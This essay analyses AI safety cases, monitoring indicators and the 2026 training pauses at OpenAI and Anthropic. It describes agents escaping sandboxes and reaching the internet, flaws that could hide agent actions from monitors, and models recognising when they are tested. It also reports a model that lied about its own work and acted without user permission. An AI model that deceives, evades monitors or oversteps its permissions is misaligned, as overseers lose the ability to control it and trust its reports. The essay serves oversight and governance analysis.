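In the bad month, the monitor missed six of 40 attempts. If its true miss rate were 5%, as claimed, it would miss six or more only about 1.4% of the time, so the company should stop relying on that figure. The sandbox failed in two of six attempts, which is weaker evidence against its claimed failure rate of 10%. The engineers can therefore see from the indicators that they should look at the monitor first, which they could not see from the total of 0.094.

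When an indicator crosses its threshold, the company has to repair the system or change its argument that the system is safe. It can also raise the threshold until the measurement passes, which is roughly what happened with the space shuttle's O-rings.

### Safety cases that change with the system

Companies in other industries usually write a safety case before deployment and seldom revise it, because revision is slow and expensive. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues argue that this won't work for the most capable AI models, whose abilities and surroundings keep changing. They propose a management system that links the claims in a safety case to current evidence. It works roughly like this:

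1. The developer writes the argument in a form that software can check for consistency.
2. It attaches safety performance indicators to the claims.
3. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the software identifies the parts of the argument that depend on the false claim.
4. People decide whether to change the model, its safeguards or the argument, and whether the model can stay in use meanwhile.

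Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the idea on a template for arguing that a model's hacking abilities pose an acceptable risk. Such an argument might rest on tests in which the model failed to break into a well-defended network. If someone finds a better way to prompt the model, those tests no longer support the claim, even though the model hasn't changed.

The proposal is a good way to keep a sound argument up to date, but it can't correct a flawed one. Cârlan and colleagues stress that the initial argument has to be correct, especially for the most severe risks. An assumption that nobody wrote down has no indicator. For example, before the Hugging Face break-in, a safety case that treated each agent as isolated might well have had no indicator for messages between agents.

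Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that safety engineering methods transfer to advanced AI at all. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment, then argue that the system is safe under stated operating conditions. They usually consider harm from intended use, not from an adversary. An agent that gets onto a public website has itself changed those conditions, and may have behaved like an adversary to do it. This is a serious objection to any claim that a safety case proves an agent safe, but it has less force against using a safety case to notice that an assumption the developer relied on no longer holds.

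### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward it for good results. OpenAI wants the documentation to eventually become a full safety case, but admits that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

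The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the process would work. The training team argues that its alignment training, containment and monitoring are good enough. Another team member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. The head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the developer must immediately carry out a plan to pause every affected run.

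That last requirement comes close to a dynamic safety case. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI also wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set levels that would block a run. This rate would be a good safety performance indicator, because a model that recognises its tests undermines every claim based on them. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

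The September proposal also sets a deadline for alerts, pausing a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Under a stricter rule that OpenAI described in August, if the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false and are otherwise expected to pause the activity. An engineer could satisfy the September rule just by acknowledging the alert, while the August rule depends on tired people choosing to stop an expensive run. A better rule would stop the run automatically unless someone shows that the alert is false.

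In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but still wouldn't be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard stopped it. He is right to count blocked attempts, because they provide most of the evidence about how often agents misbehave and which barriers stop them.

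By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use and then to outside customers, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). An internal advisory group "may" review these decisions, which suggests that its review is optional.

### What made companies pause in 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's August pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, a threshold OpenAI had defined in advance. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment, but didn't say how much would be enough. That run restarted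 on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Acting on early evidence was sensible, since waiting for certainty would have meant training a possibly dangerous model further under the old safeguards. OpenAI also resumed work in stages, letting each type of work restart once it met the new security requirements and moving safety research to the new environments first.

OpenAI said in August that it had designed its new network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not by itself give an agent internet access. On 20 September, a research model got limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI was still installing the controls in August, so they may not have covered the model's environment. Either way, the claim that these models could not reach the internet was false, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

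Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes. The agents found unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the problems and restarted training on 1 October. It said the tests had found no internet route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

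That is a weaker claim than "no route". OpenAI had also tested its research environments by attacking them during the August pause, so the number of weaknesses left in September suggests that it had resumed too easily. Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the September result. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported vulnerabilities they had found earlier in the year, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

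OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more often went ahead without the user's permission. It was not one of the models in the September pause. OpenAI has shelved only this version, because it hopes to train the same base model further.

Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that on 30 November Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to the first stage of training its next model, and that no particular incident caused it.

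| Decision | Trigger | Limit set beforehand | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August pause | Break-in at Hugging Face, and signs of "Critical" hacking ability | Yes, for hacking ability | Stronger safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, September pause | A model reached the internet | None reported | Repairs after agents had attacked the defences |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse test results than the previous model | None reported | Further training of the base model |
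| Anthropic, November delay | A decision to meet a higher safety standard | None reported | Satisfactory safety progress by January |

Only one of the five triggers in the table involved a limit that the company is known to have set in advance. Neither company appears to have published a number that outsiders could have used to tell when work could resume. The decisions are good evidence that AI companies can stop work when they want to, but they provide little evidence about whether the companies would stop unwillingly.

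### What the company frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They think a good policy sets one threshold for a measure of risk and another for a measure of the safeguards. If the risk reaches its threshold, the safeguards must reach theirs, and the company pauses if it can't achieve that.

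| Company | Overall | Treating and monitoring risks | Commitment to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 25% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 50% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 21% | 25% or less |

None of the 12 companies gave a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often users can get round them. Ten barely mentioned tracking outside changes that raise risk, such as more capable attackers.

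The policies are weakest on learning from surprises. Nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on monitoring for new kinds of risk after release, though Meta's commitments were among the more detailed. No company scored above 10% on updating its models of how harm could occur after red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. On paper, most companies had no process for finding new risks in use, and none had a proper process for revising its risk model when testers found them.

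The scores measure written promises, not companies' actions, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. They also predate the incidents of 2026. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI now reconsiders its safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months and must revise them if further training or a new integration raises the risk. This is an improvement, but the triggers described are changes OpenAI makes itself, so a near miss in an unchanged system might not prompt a revision before the next six-monthly check.

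OpenAI applies the framework to models it has released. It applies it to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. Several of the 2026 incidents happened in training or evaluation, so a policy aimed mainly at released models would have missed much of the evidence.

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's policy half marks for a commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic weakened that commitment in February 2026, when it released a version that dropped the pledge for cases where the company has no significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

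### Should the pause be automatic?

An automatic pause rule is hard to dispute when the estimate worsens, but like any alarm, it will have some false positives. Staff who have sat through many needless pauses will look for ways to avoid the next one. A company can switch off a monitor that triggers too often, just as a hospital can switch off an overactive sepsis alarm.

Automatic rules also give companies an incentive to keep poor logs. In the bad month, the sandbox's log recorded all six attempts that the monitor missed. If it had recorded only two of them, both of which the sandbox contained, the estimate would have been 0.025 harmful events a month, half the threshold. The company would then have kept running the agent at a loss. To reduce this incentive, a company could treat gaps in its logs as a reason to restrict the agent.

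People can also game the measure. A proposal from OpenAI's leaders, reported on 1 December, would set shared capability limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The main measure would be perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without reaching the limit. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures either, because they come from its internal code.

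Discretion avoids some of these problems, since people can respond to a danger that no rule anticipated, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. But managers who can change thresholds tend to do so when the thresholds become inconvenient. xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded those for hacking ability, and the final policy, published that August, no longer contained them. Stelling and colleagues don't show that exceeding the thresholds led to their removal, but an outsider can't rule it out.

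OpenAI loosened its rules in April 2025, having previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice* reports that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical" model if a competitor had already released something similar. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a comparable clause, on the grounds that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. If every company reasons this way, each can match the least careful one, and the total risk grows even though each company thinks it added little.

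Pausing alone puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI says its autumn pause hurt it competitively, and that it didn't know whether other companies were applying comparable standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The harm may still be smaller than managers fear, since Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day it announced its delay, though one day's rise is weak evidence.

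David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in the autumn. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports his view that OpenAI rushes from launch to launch with too little room for care, and that new rules won't be enough without a change of culture. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that people determined to game a rule will manage it. They probably will, but a written threshold at least makes the gaming visible.

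The right response depends on what has gone wrong. If a system connects to the internet even once, the claim that it has no route there is false, so the affected runs should stop automatically. A rise in the estimate from 0.02 to 0.094 depends on priors and a handful of events, so people should decide how to respond. They should have a deadline, put their reasons in writing, and include someone who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date. Nobody should be able to change a threshold while an alarm is active, and an outside evaluator should check the repairs before the system resumes.
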